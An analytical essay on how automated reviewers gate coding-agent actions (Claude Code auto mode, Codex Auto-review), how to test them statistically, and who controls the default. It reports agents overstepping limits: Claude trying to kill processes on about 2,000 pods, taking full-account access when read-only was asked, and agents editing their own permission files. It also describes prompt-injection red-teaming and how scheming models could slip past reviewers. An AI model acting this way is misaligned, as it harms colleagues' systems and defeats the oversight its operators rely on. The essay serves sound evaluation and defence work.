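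Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. One likely drawback is that a stricter reading also blocks actions that users did mean to allow. The current rule that the user must name the branch is strict as written, but the classifier still has to interpret it and can misapply it.

An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. Suppose the shop's owner approves a refund to a new card on Monday because a customer's old card was stolen. On Tuesday, the agent proposes refunding another customer to a new card. A reviewer that had read Monday's conversation might treat the earlier approval as a precedent. Anthropic now treats an approval as covering one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. The shop's harness avoids the problem because it ties each approval to one exact call.

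The classifier also enforces restrictions that users state in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user withdraws the condition, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check, so the block may be lost if compaction removes the instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

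### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's faults

Intelligibberish's sceptical article *Claude Code Auto Mode* argues that the classifier runs on the same technology as the agent and has the same basic limitations. If so, the two models may make the same mistakes, and adding the classifier would help less than its catch rate suggests.

An automated reviewer can miss many more errors than its test results suggest if it shares the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 refunds for the week are wrong and the reviewer catches nine in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, two wrong refunds get through. Now suppose ten of the 20 are wrong because the agent misunderstood a new line in the returns policy, and the reviewer misunderstands it too. All ten get through, along with one of the others, making 11. The reviewer would still catch 90% of the errors in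 a test that contained no mistakes of this kind.

In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier that approves its actions can run on closely related models. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but if that model is unavailable, Anthropic may use the same model that is running the agent. Users can now choose the classifier's model.

Two copies of one model can reach different decisions if they have different instructions and read different material. Anthropic's tests support this, because the classifier caught more overreach when it did not see the agent's prose. OpenAI's separation of roles relies on the same idea. These measures mainly protect against a reviewer that the agent persuades or that is biased toward finishing the task, and less against both models misinterpreting the same policy.

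The misread-consent error looks like a fault of this kind, since the agent and the classifier both take "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. It doesn't prove that the models share a particular weakness, because a hurried person might read the remark the same way. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, so some errors may come from limited ability and become rarer as models improve. A direct test would be to give the same harmful actions to reviewers from the agent's own model family and from other families, then compare which actions each reviewer missed. Neither company's account of how it built its reviewer includes such a comparison.

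Ordinary software is useful here because it doesn't interpret anything. A harness that compares a refund with a $50 limit will not misread the returns policy, and it gives the same result however the agent describes the payment. But it can't determine whether a lamp in a photo is broken, so the shop would still need a model or a person for that.

### The limits both companies state

In tests of OpenAI's Auto-review by people and automated attackers, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised. They were working on fixes but did not expect a system of this type ever to provide firm security guarantees. They describe Auto-review as a compromise that gives up the predictability of traditional security software for the ability to judge varied situations.

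They also warn that Auto-review does not defend against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Anthropic designed its classifier mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes, because it had examples of both from internal use. In March, Anthropic said it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The classifier could still block such a model's actions if they broke a rule, whatever reason the model gave, but it would miss harm done through steps that each looked acceptable. Both companies also suggest monitoring the agent's written reasoning, which could expose a harmful plan behind harmless-looking actions.

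In March, Anthropic said that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, when it announced auto mode as the default on several plans, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A team can do this in auto mode by using ask rules, which still bring up a prompt for the actions they match and leave the others to the classifier.

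## Testing an agent before its actions run without approval

The shop's owner wants refunds of up to $50, paid to the original card, to go out without a clerk. About 1,800 of the week's 2,000 refunds would qualify. Before turning on the switch, the owner needs to know how many wrong refunds would go out and how many correct ones the checks would stop. A full test has six steps:

1. Write down which actions the switch will cover and what result will count as a pass.
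2. Collect ordinary cases from real work, and harmful ones from wherever the shop can find them.
3. Do a shadow run, a trial in which the harness records the agent's decisions for staff to score but carries none of them out.
4. Measure the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that get through) and the false-block rate.
5. Ask outsiders to attack the system.
6. Turn the switch on for a small group.

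Anthropic and OpenAI have published results for several of these steps, but their posts don't include a numerical pass mark set beforehand. A Utah regulator gives one for agents that renew prescriptions.

### Setting the pass mark first

Utah lets companies test AI agents under agreements that temporarily relax some state rules. One agreement covers Legion, whose agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilots, a physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches a pharmacy, and physicians must agree with the agent more than 98% of the time. Physicians check the next 1,000 requests after the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and the threshold rises to 99%. After that, they review a random sample each month.

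An owner who chooses the passing mark after seeing the result can usually find a reason to call the result good enough. Utah limits this temptation by requiring its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession to approve any benchmarks a company proposes before anyone signs an agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance to the next phase. The office also expects companies to tell the public which phase a pilot is in and when it changed phase, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

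Utah's first agreement of this kind was with a company called Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has similar phases. Physicians review 250 patients' renewals before they go out, then 1,000 patients' renewals after they go out, and then 5 to 10% of all renewals each month. The draft lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no required level for any of these measures.

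Defining the class of actions to test needs as much care as setting the number of tests. Doctronic's agent is allowed to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). At first, the pilot could advance after 250 filled prescriptions of any kind. The office now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and ten of antidepressants could have qualified the agent to renew both. The shop would have the same problem if nearly all its test refunds were for broken lamps and the switch also covered late deliveries.

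The owner should also record which model, instructions, returns policy and harness rules the test covers. Changing any of them could change the error rate, so the result applies only to that combination.

A weakness of Legion's marks is that they apply to the observed rate, which depends partly on luck. With four disagreements in 250 cases, an agent passes at 98.4% agreement, but its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. An agent that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing the first phase. The second phase would almost certainly reveal the problem, but by then the agent's prescriptions would be going out before a physician had checked them.

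### How many refunds to check

The owner can allow for luck by applying the pass mark to a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate were above that bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The owner requires the bound to be below 0.5%, or one wrong refund in 200.

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no errors. If the agent gets a share *p* of refunds wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* refunds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 600 refunds, this chance is 5% when *p* is 0.498%, so a test of 600 refunds with no errors just passes. Dividing 3 by the number of refunds gives almost the same value of *p*. When the test finds errors, the owner needs the chance of finding that many or fewer, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

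| Wrong refunds found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in 600 | 0% | 0.498% | Just passes |
| 2 in 1,200 | 0.17% | 0.524% | Fails |
| 2 in 1,300 | 0.15% | 0.484% | Passes |

Two errors in 1,200 is a third of the permitted rate of 0.5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 0.5%.

A small test can also fail a good agent. Suppose the agent gets one refund in 500 wrong, well within the limit. It has only a 30% chance of handling 600 refunds without an error. With 3,000 refunds, the owner can accept up to eight errors, and the same agent passes about 85% of the time. Collecting 3,000 qualifying refunds would take the shop about 12 days, and checking them at a minute each would take 50 hours.

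These calculations assume that errors are independent. If 40 customers complain about one faulty batch and the agent misreads the rule that covers it, the shop will see 40 errors with a single cause. A test with no errors may mean only that no such batch came up. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, allows for this dependence by treating each software project as a cluster when it calculates its intervals. The shop could group refunds by product or by the policy rule that applies.

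### Why repeated checking weakens the test

An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% should fail, but it has about a 5% chance of passing a single test that allows no errors in 600 refunds. Suppose the owner finds an error and keeps testing, because one error in 950 refunds would also pass, as would two in 1,260 or three in 1,550. Each of those results would be a valid pass if the owner had chosen that sample size at the start. But the agent now has four chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing to about 11%.

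Retesting after small changes is riskier because an agent can eventually pass by chance. If the owner rewords the agent's instructions after each failure and tests it on another 600 refunds, an agent that never improves has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

The owner can avoid this by choosing the sample size and the number of checks in advance and making each check stricter. With four planned checks, the owner could require 98.75% confidence at each instead of 95%, which raises the smallest error-free sample that would pass from about 600 to 875.

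Retesting the agent on the same refunds can also overstate its improvement, because a new instruction may fix the cases that failed without helping with others. Some cases should therefore stay hidden from whoever adjusts the agent.

### Finding enough harmful cases

Ordinary work contains too few harmful actions to measure a miss rate. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, someone has to label all 10,000 to get 10 useful cases. Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode used one set of ordinary actions and two sets of harmful ones. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and sample sizes.

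| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second, reasoning stage prevents about 810 safe actions from being blocked but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Most developers would probably accept that trade if the worst outcome were losing an afternoon of work, but perhaps not if the agent could destroy a customer database.

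Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" because the 52 cases come from real sessions. Nine misses in 52 give an interval of about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half the published one or nearly twice it. (The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may also find those harder to catch.

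The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval because it is about twenty times larger, but that interval applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated. The miss rate could be higher or lower for real leaks that look different, and generating another 10,000 similar attempts wouldn't help Anthropic measure it.

OpenAI also relied on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contained few of the dangerous situations it wanted to test. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories: running code from elsewhere, leaking secrets and uploading data to outside parties. Across all injection categories, which also include destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate was 90.2%, according to a footnote.

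The researchers say that Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with it. They may be right about those cases, but deciding after a test which misses matter has the same weakness as choosing the pass mark afterwards. A stronger test would have people rate how serious each case is before Auto-review assesses it.

Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents. In this test, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so a reviewer that stopped a harmless step and missed the harmful one would still get credit for the run. Longer runs give the reviewer more chances to reject something.

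OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own product. OpenAI's post gives no sample sizes for its safety tests, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them. Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which scored 83%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

The shop owner can test with refunds that staff later found to be wrong, then add invented ones, such as a claim for a lamp that another clerk has already refunded. If an automated reviewer caught all 29 of 29 wrong refunds, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be just under 10%. If it missed one, the test would need 46 cases to keep that bound below 10%.

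### Measuring false blocks

To measure how Auto-review handles harmless actions, OpenAI used real requests that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% count as mistakes, but some users may have clicked "approve" without reading, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse those requests.

Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions. Most of the difference comes from the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer, and the reviewer denied 0.9% of those, or about 0.065% of all actions.

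A small false-block rate adds up over a session. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, even if every action is harmless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". False blocks alone could produce that figure, so someone would have to read the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

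*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers that judge plausible but wrong code changes, reports separately how often they accept wrong changes and how often they reject correct ones. It also calculates what share of accepted changes would be correct, given the share of submitted changes that are wrong. This calculation is needed because a test set usually contains a far higher share of wrong changes than ordinary work does.

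Suppose the shop's automated reviewer lets through one wrong refund in ten and stops one correct refund in a hundred. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, about 0.1% of the refunds that go out will be wrong, well below the owner's limit. If one proposal in six is wrong, close to the share the code study uses, that figure rises to about 2%. The reviewer's error rates are the same in both cases, so the owner can't judge the whole system from them alone.

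### Running the agent in the shadows

In a shadow run, the shop's agent handles each complaint up to the point of payment. The harness records the payment the agent would have made, such as $32 to the original card, but doesn't send it. A clerk handles the same complaint without seeing the agent's decision and pays the customer. The owner then compares the two decisions.

The clerk should decide independently because people tend to follow an agent's recommendation, as the analysts in the farm trial did. Utah's first phase resembles a shadow run because no prescription goes out on the agent's decision alone. But the physician reviews a decision the agent has already made, which could make the agreement rate higher than if physicians decided separately.

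After five months, the agent in the Doctronic pilot had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The agent had referred the remaining 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

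An agreement rate of 91% would be far below Legion's 98% mark, but a physician who asks for a blood test hasn't found that the renewal was wrong. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic, which had the most to gain from low risk ratings, had rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

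The shop should record different kinds of disagreement separately. Paying the wrong person is an error, but a clerk who would have asked for another photo may only be more cautious than the agent. If the owner counts both as errors, a good agent can fail the test because the clerk was more careful.

The clerk also makes mistakes. Suppose the clerk gets 1% of refunds wrong and the agent 0.2%. In 600 refunds, the clerk will make about six errors and the agent about one, so most of their disagreements will come from the clerk's errors. An owner who treats the clerk as always right would fail the agent, even though it is more accurate. Mistakes that the clerk and the agent share are harder to catch, because they produce no disagreement.

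A better reference comes from two people who label the same cases separately, with a procedure for settling their differences. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* used this method to check a classifier's estimate of the share of security rules that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. Two people labelled 180 rules without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's. The classifier's estimate was 16.6%, well above what the human labels supported, largely because of one repeated mistake. It counted a rule as enforceable whenever the rule mentioned something the controls could block, even if they couldn't express the rule's full condition. Labelling more rules with the same classifier would have repeated the mistake.

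The researchers also took 60 rules from each of the classifier's three answer groups, although one group was far larger than the others, then weighted the results to restore the real proportions. The shop could similarly recheck every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If 20 of 500 rechecked agreements were wrong, the owner would know that the clerk and the agent shared a misunderstanding, and roughly how common it was.

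A model can also give different answers to the same case. The code reviewer study measures this as a flip rate, the share of repeated reviews in which the verdict changed. If the shop's agent approves a refund on one run and refuses it on the next, the recorded result depends partly on chance. Running the agent several times on a few hundred refund requests would show how often this happens, but the repeats shouldn't count as new requests in the sample.

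Shadow runs work well for refunds because each payment is nearly independent of the next, but they work less well for an agent whose next step depends on the result of the last one. If the harness doesn't let a coding agent install a package, for example, the agent can't run the tests that need it, so the trial ends early or continues with an invented result. A shadow run also can't show how people respond. Some customers may make more doubtful claims once they notice that small refunds arrive within seconds.

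### Asking outsiders to attack

Developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of, so they also need outside testers to attack the agent. In August 2026, Anthropic published results from two outside groups.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI models and sells software for monitoring agents, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on the shared attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

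The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the hidden set is better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version's miss rate on the hidden set was also 12%, the new version's would be nearly 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from attacks that Anthropic had seen. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use.

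Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot without giving miss rates. It raises the question of whether a reviewer should block a harmful change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Every tester has to settle this beforehand because it affects the miss rate. A reviewer that waits until publication will seem to miss the earlier step. Neither company says who paid for the work.

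Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end in similar ways. If each scenario provides only one independent result, the sample is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. The right bound is probably between these two, and a breakdown by scenario would help estimate it.

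The test also provides little evidence about the auto mode classifier, because the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Even with all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly how much a reviewer can help, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the newer version could perform differently.

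Neither upper bound covers new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the current model may work better. Willison, an independent software developer, thought auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. Later that month, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works against auto mode 80% of the time. Both results can be correct, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

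Outsiders also attacked Doctronic's agent and found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. A similar conclusion would be less reassuring for the shop, because someone who finds a way to get refunds they aren't owed can use it again and tell others. The owner should therefore treat one successful attack as a fault to fix, not as one error in 600.

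### Starting with a small group

If the agent passes the shadow run and the shop has fixed what the attackers found, the owner can let the agent pay some refunds. The harness could choose one qualifying order in twenty at random, about 90 a week, and leave the rest to the clerk. The agent could then pay out at most $4,500 a week. Checking all 90 afterwards would take the clerk about an hour and a half each week, and the clerk would have checked 600 in just under seven weeks. In Utah's second phase, physicians similarly review the agent's decisions after the prescriptions have gone out.

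The random choice makes the two groups comparable. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but it did not assign sessions to the two modes at random. Anthropic did the analysis itself, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

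The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published rates, 63 sessions would be harmful under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Nothing suggests that these are the real numbers, but without the real ones, the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm per session.

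The shop can avoid this problem by checking every refund in the small group and an equal number that the clerk handled. Six or seven weeks may still be too short to include a change in the returns policy or the Christmas rush, so a pass applies only to the conditions that occurred during the test.

### Better than what?

Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on the alternative. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, is a large improvement for someone who has turned off every permission check, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully.

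Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Who or what checks | Share caught | Dangerous actions let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | 10 |
| People like the testers Anthropic hired | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, at its March rate for real overreach | 83% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, at its rate on the testers' commands | 89% | 1.1 |
| An imagined careful reviewer | 90% | 1.0 |

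Auto mode prevents most of the harm compared with the testers. At 89%, it is slightly worse than the careful reviewer, but the uncertainty in the March result is much larger than that difference. With a miss rate of 9% to 30%, auto mode would let through 0.9 to 3 of the 10 actions, so it could be about as good as the careful reviewer or three times worse.

In August, Anthropic said that it had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable comparison for a default setting, since few users are unusually careful. A bank with trained reviewers and short queues would need to measure how many harmful actions its own staff catch, rather than assume 90%, because volunteers using even the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped only about 76%.

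The shop's owner can compare the agent with the 0.5% error limit or with the current process, and the two comparisons can lead to different verdicts. At present, 20 of the 2,000 weekly refunds are wrong before the clerk reviews them. If the clerk catches 15% of those, 17 still go out, or about 0.85% of all refunds, so the current process would fail the owner's limit. If the automatic process had a true error rate of 0.6%, it would fail too, but customers would receive fewer wrong refunds than they do now. The owner could reasonably keep the switch off until the agent improves, but leaving the clerk's approval unchanged would not bring the error rate closer to 0.5%.

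## Who should decide to turn automatic action on

The shop's owner sets the pass mark, reads the test results, controls the switch and loses the money if the agent pays the wrong people. With a commercial coding agent, these roles belong to different people. The agent's developer runs most of the tests, an administrator at a customer's company controls the settings, and an engineer there starts the task. A colleague on another team may own the data that the agent deletes.

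### Four decisions behind one switch

Someone has to decide whether to make automatic-action mode available, whether to make it the default, whether to turn it on for an organisation, and whether to use it for a particular task. In Claude Code, three different parties make these decisions.

| Decision | Who holds it | How they make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the mode available | Anthropic | Chooses which models and cloud services support auto mode, and can temporarily turn it off from its servers |
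| Make it the default | Anthropic | Builds a starting mode into each version of the software |
| Turn it on for an organisation | The administrator | Sets a starting mode, or removes auto mode, through managed settings |
| Use it for one task | The user | Presses Shift+Tab, or names a mode when starting the session |

A mode that is available but stays off until somebody selects it follows the consent rule. Making it the default puts it under the veto rule, because it then takes effect unless somebody objects. Changing the default therefore affects far more people than adding an option to a menu, even though it doesn't change what the software can do.

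A user can switch Claude Code to auto mode with very little effort. According to Anthropic, switching with Shift+Tab requires no confirmation. In Manual mode, where a person approves actions, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who only wants to get past one prompt can therefore change who reviews the rest of the session. Claude Code omits this option when an ask rule caused the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

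Codex still has a person as its default reviewer, so automatic review there follows the consent rule.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic extended auto mode in stages during 2026, first by making it available to more customers and then by making it the starting mode.

| Date | What changed | Decision affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 24 | Preview for the Team plan | Availability |
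| May 30 | Customers of three cloud services can opt in with an environment variable, a setting outside the program | Availability |
| July | General availability on July 10; the cloud customers no longer need the variable | Availability |
| August 14 | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode | Default |
| September 25 and 28 | Interactive sessions start in auto mode on cloud services, then on every plan | Default |
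| October 22 | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, starting the following week | Default |

Accounts of the March preview differ on whether administrators had to approve auto mode. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that they did. Anthropic's announcement describes that requirement only for the desktop app, where auto mode stayed off until an organisation turned it on. In the terminal and in Visual Studio Code, developers could enable the mode themselves, and an administrator who objected had to disable it.

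Anthropic (2026) introduced auto mode on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry as something customers had to opt into. Anthropic's July release note said the mode was now available there without the opt-in variable. Users still had to select it, which is why Anthropic could correctly write in August that it remained "opt-in" on the same services. Whether users could select it also depended on the model. In September, emi (2026) found in *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* that the option appeared with some models and not with others.

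In August, Anthropic announced plans to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and cloud customers within a month, but the change took about seven weeks. Interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code now start in auto mode on every plan and provider unless a setting overrides this. If the chosen model doesn't support auto mode, the session starts in Manual. Sessions also start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although users can still switch to auto mode.

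On September 29, Anthropic made unattended runs start in auto mode for customers on outside cloud services or with usage reporting turned off, and on October 16 it reversed the change, according to its release notes. These runs now start in Manual, and any call that needs approval fails unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it. Naming the mode in each script protects against changes to the default, which could have altered the behaviour of a company's overnight scripts twice in 17 days without the company deciding anything.

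Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has one setting that lets an organisation's members use "Automatically approve" and another that starts new tasks in that mode. The first is on by default. The second is on by default for Pro, Max and Team but off for Enterprise. If an Enterprise administrator changes nothing, new Cowork tasks will start with approvals, while new Claude Code sessions will start without them. Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations in its other apps.

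### Anthropic's reasons, and the doubts

Anthropic mainly argued that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and its tests support this within the limits already described. It also argued that prompts were leading people to choose less safe settings. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving towards skipping permission checks altogether.

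Anthropic also wanted agents to work for longer without stopping. At Nuro, agents run research experiments overnight and leave finished pull requests for the morning. Adobe uses auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the result. Among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned users to auto mode at random, so more active developers may have been quicker to try it. The number of pull requests is also weak evidence of whether the extra code was useful.

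These are reasons to offer auto mode, but weaker reasons to choose it for someone who hasn't asked. Anthropic sells the agent's work and probably benefits when the agent runs for longer. On the day of the announcement, the company also stopped charging subscribers on individual and Team plans for the classifier's computation, which removed one reason to turn the mode off. The safety claim may still be right, but Anthropic chose the standard for judging whether the default is safe while having a financial interest in that default.

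Independent commentators were more cautious. Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, advised users to build some trust in a coding agent before relying on auto mode. Hall also noted that OpenAI had at one point kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of auto mode as a precaution. If so, OpenAI was deciding model by model whether to offer auto mode, because a stronger agent can do more damage when a reviewer misses something.

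Willison read the change as a sign of great confidence. At a conference in July, Anthropic staff had told him that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The staff's wide use of the mode suggests that Anthropic believes its own results. It is weaker evidence for a small firm, whose staff can't walk over to the people who build the classifier when the classifier makes a mistake.

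### How an organisation enforces its choice

An administrator's decision has little effect if each employee can undo it. In Claude Code, managed settings override a user's own settings file. Of the two main controls, `defaultMode` sets only the mode in which sessions start, so an employee can still choose another mode at start-up or switch later. `disableAutoMode` removes auto mode from the choices, and a session set to start in auto mode starts in Manual instead. Anthropic says that a session already running in auto mode now leaves it when the administrator's setting arrives. In older versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

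Codex separates preferences from limits by putting them in different files. In the setup OpenAI uses for its own staff (OpenAI, 2026), an ordinary configuration file selects automatic review. A requirements file, which users cannot override, allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes, so nobody can choose full access. OpenAI can vary these configurations by team, user group or environment. A company could use the same method to set stricter limits for its payments team than for its internal wiki team.

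Settings files also need protection from the projects an agent works on. A project downloaded from a stranger can contain its own Claude Code settings. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code ignore a project file that selects auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic says that since September, project settings have also been unable to turn off a sandbox that an administrator requires.

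The agent itself might also make changes. If it can edit the file that holds its permissions, it can remove its own gate, perhaps only because a blocked command is slowing down the task. In auto mode, Claude Code has the classifier check edits to protected settings even when an allow rule covers them. The classifier also blocks the agent from typing into its own interface, which Anthropic treats as an attempt to change the agent's permissions, and from launching another agent without approvals or a sandbox. In late October, Anthropic added a prompt before the agent's file tools can edit the local copy of an organisation's settings, and Claude Code began refusing stored copies that fail verification.

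These protections have gaps. In the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code can write to protected files without asking, so an organisation that depends on those files needs to disable that mode too. Mods, a newer feature that lets add-ons change how Claude Code behaves, also weaken the separation. Since November 9, mods that Claude writes during a session turn on without asking in auto mode, and mods can make tool calls without a permission prompt even if the user has an ask rule. Deny rules and organisation policies still apply to those calls.

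For the refund agent, the simplest protection is to keep the action flag where the agent's login can't write to it. The owner's login can change the flag, and the harness reads it before every payment.

### The case for each decider

Users know the most about the task. An engineer, for example, knows whether a folder is a scratch copy and whether anyone else is using a server. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, a judgement that only the user can make. However, a user's experience is poor evidence about rare errors. If an agent does serious harm in one session in 1,000, a user has about a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 sessions. Following Hall's advice to build trust first will reveal frequent failures, but is unlikely to reveal rare, serious ones.

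One person's choice can also affect people who never agreed to it. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say whose jobs these were, but on a shared cluster they could easily have belonged to colleagues who didn't know about the session.

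An administrator can take those colleagues into account, and knows which of the company's systems to list as trusted in the settings that Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes. The administrator also works for the employer that will have to repair the damage. The drawback is that administrators are further from the work. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings, which gave everyone the same rules and ended the need to maintain lists of allowed commands by hand. A single setting can't reflect how differently 550 people work, although narrower rules for particular teams can partly correct for this.

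The developer has test data that no customer could collect. It sees failures across many organisations, including attempts that the classifier stopped. At Anthropic, for example, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. When the developer learns of such a pattern, it can improve the reviewer for every customer, and it can withdraw the mode from its servers if a serious flaw appears. But it doesn't know how much harm a wrong action would do to a particular customer. It also gains from wider use, while the customer bears the damage from a mistake such as a deleted database.

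An independent evaluator has less reason to favour the product and can look for failures that the developer didn't consider. Outside groups supplied some of the evidence in Anthropic's case, but the company doesn't describe either of them as having a say in the decision. A veto would make an evaluator's findings harder to ignore, but the evaluator would need income that doesn't depend on its answer. It still couldn't judge whether a particular shop can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

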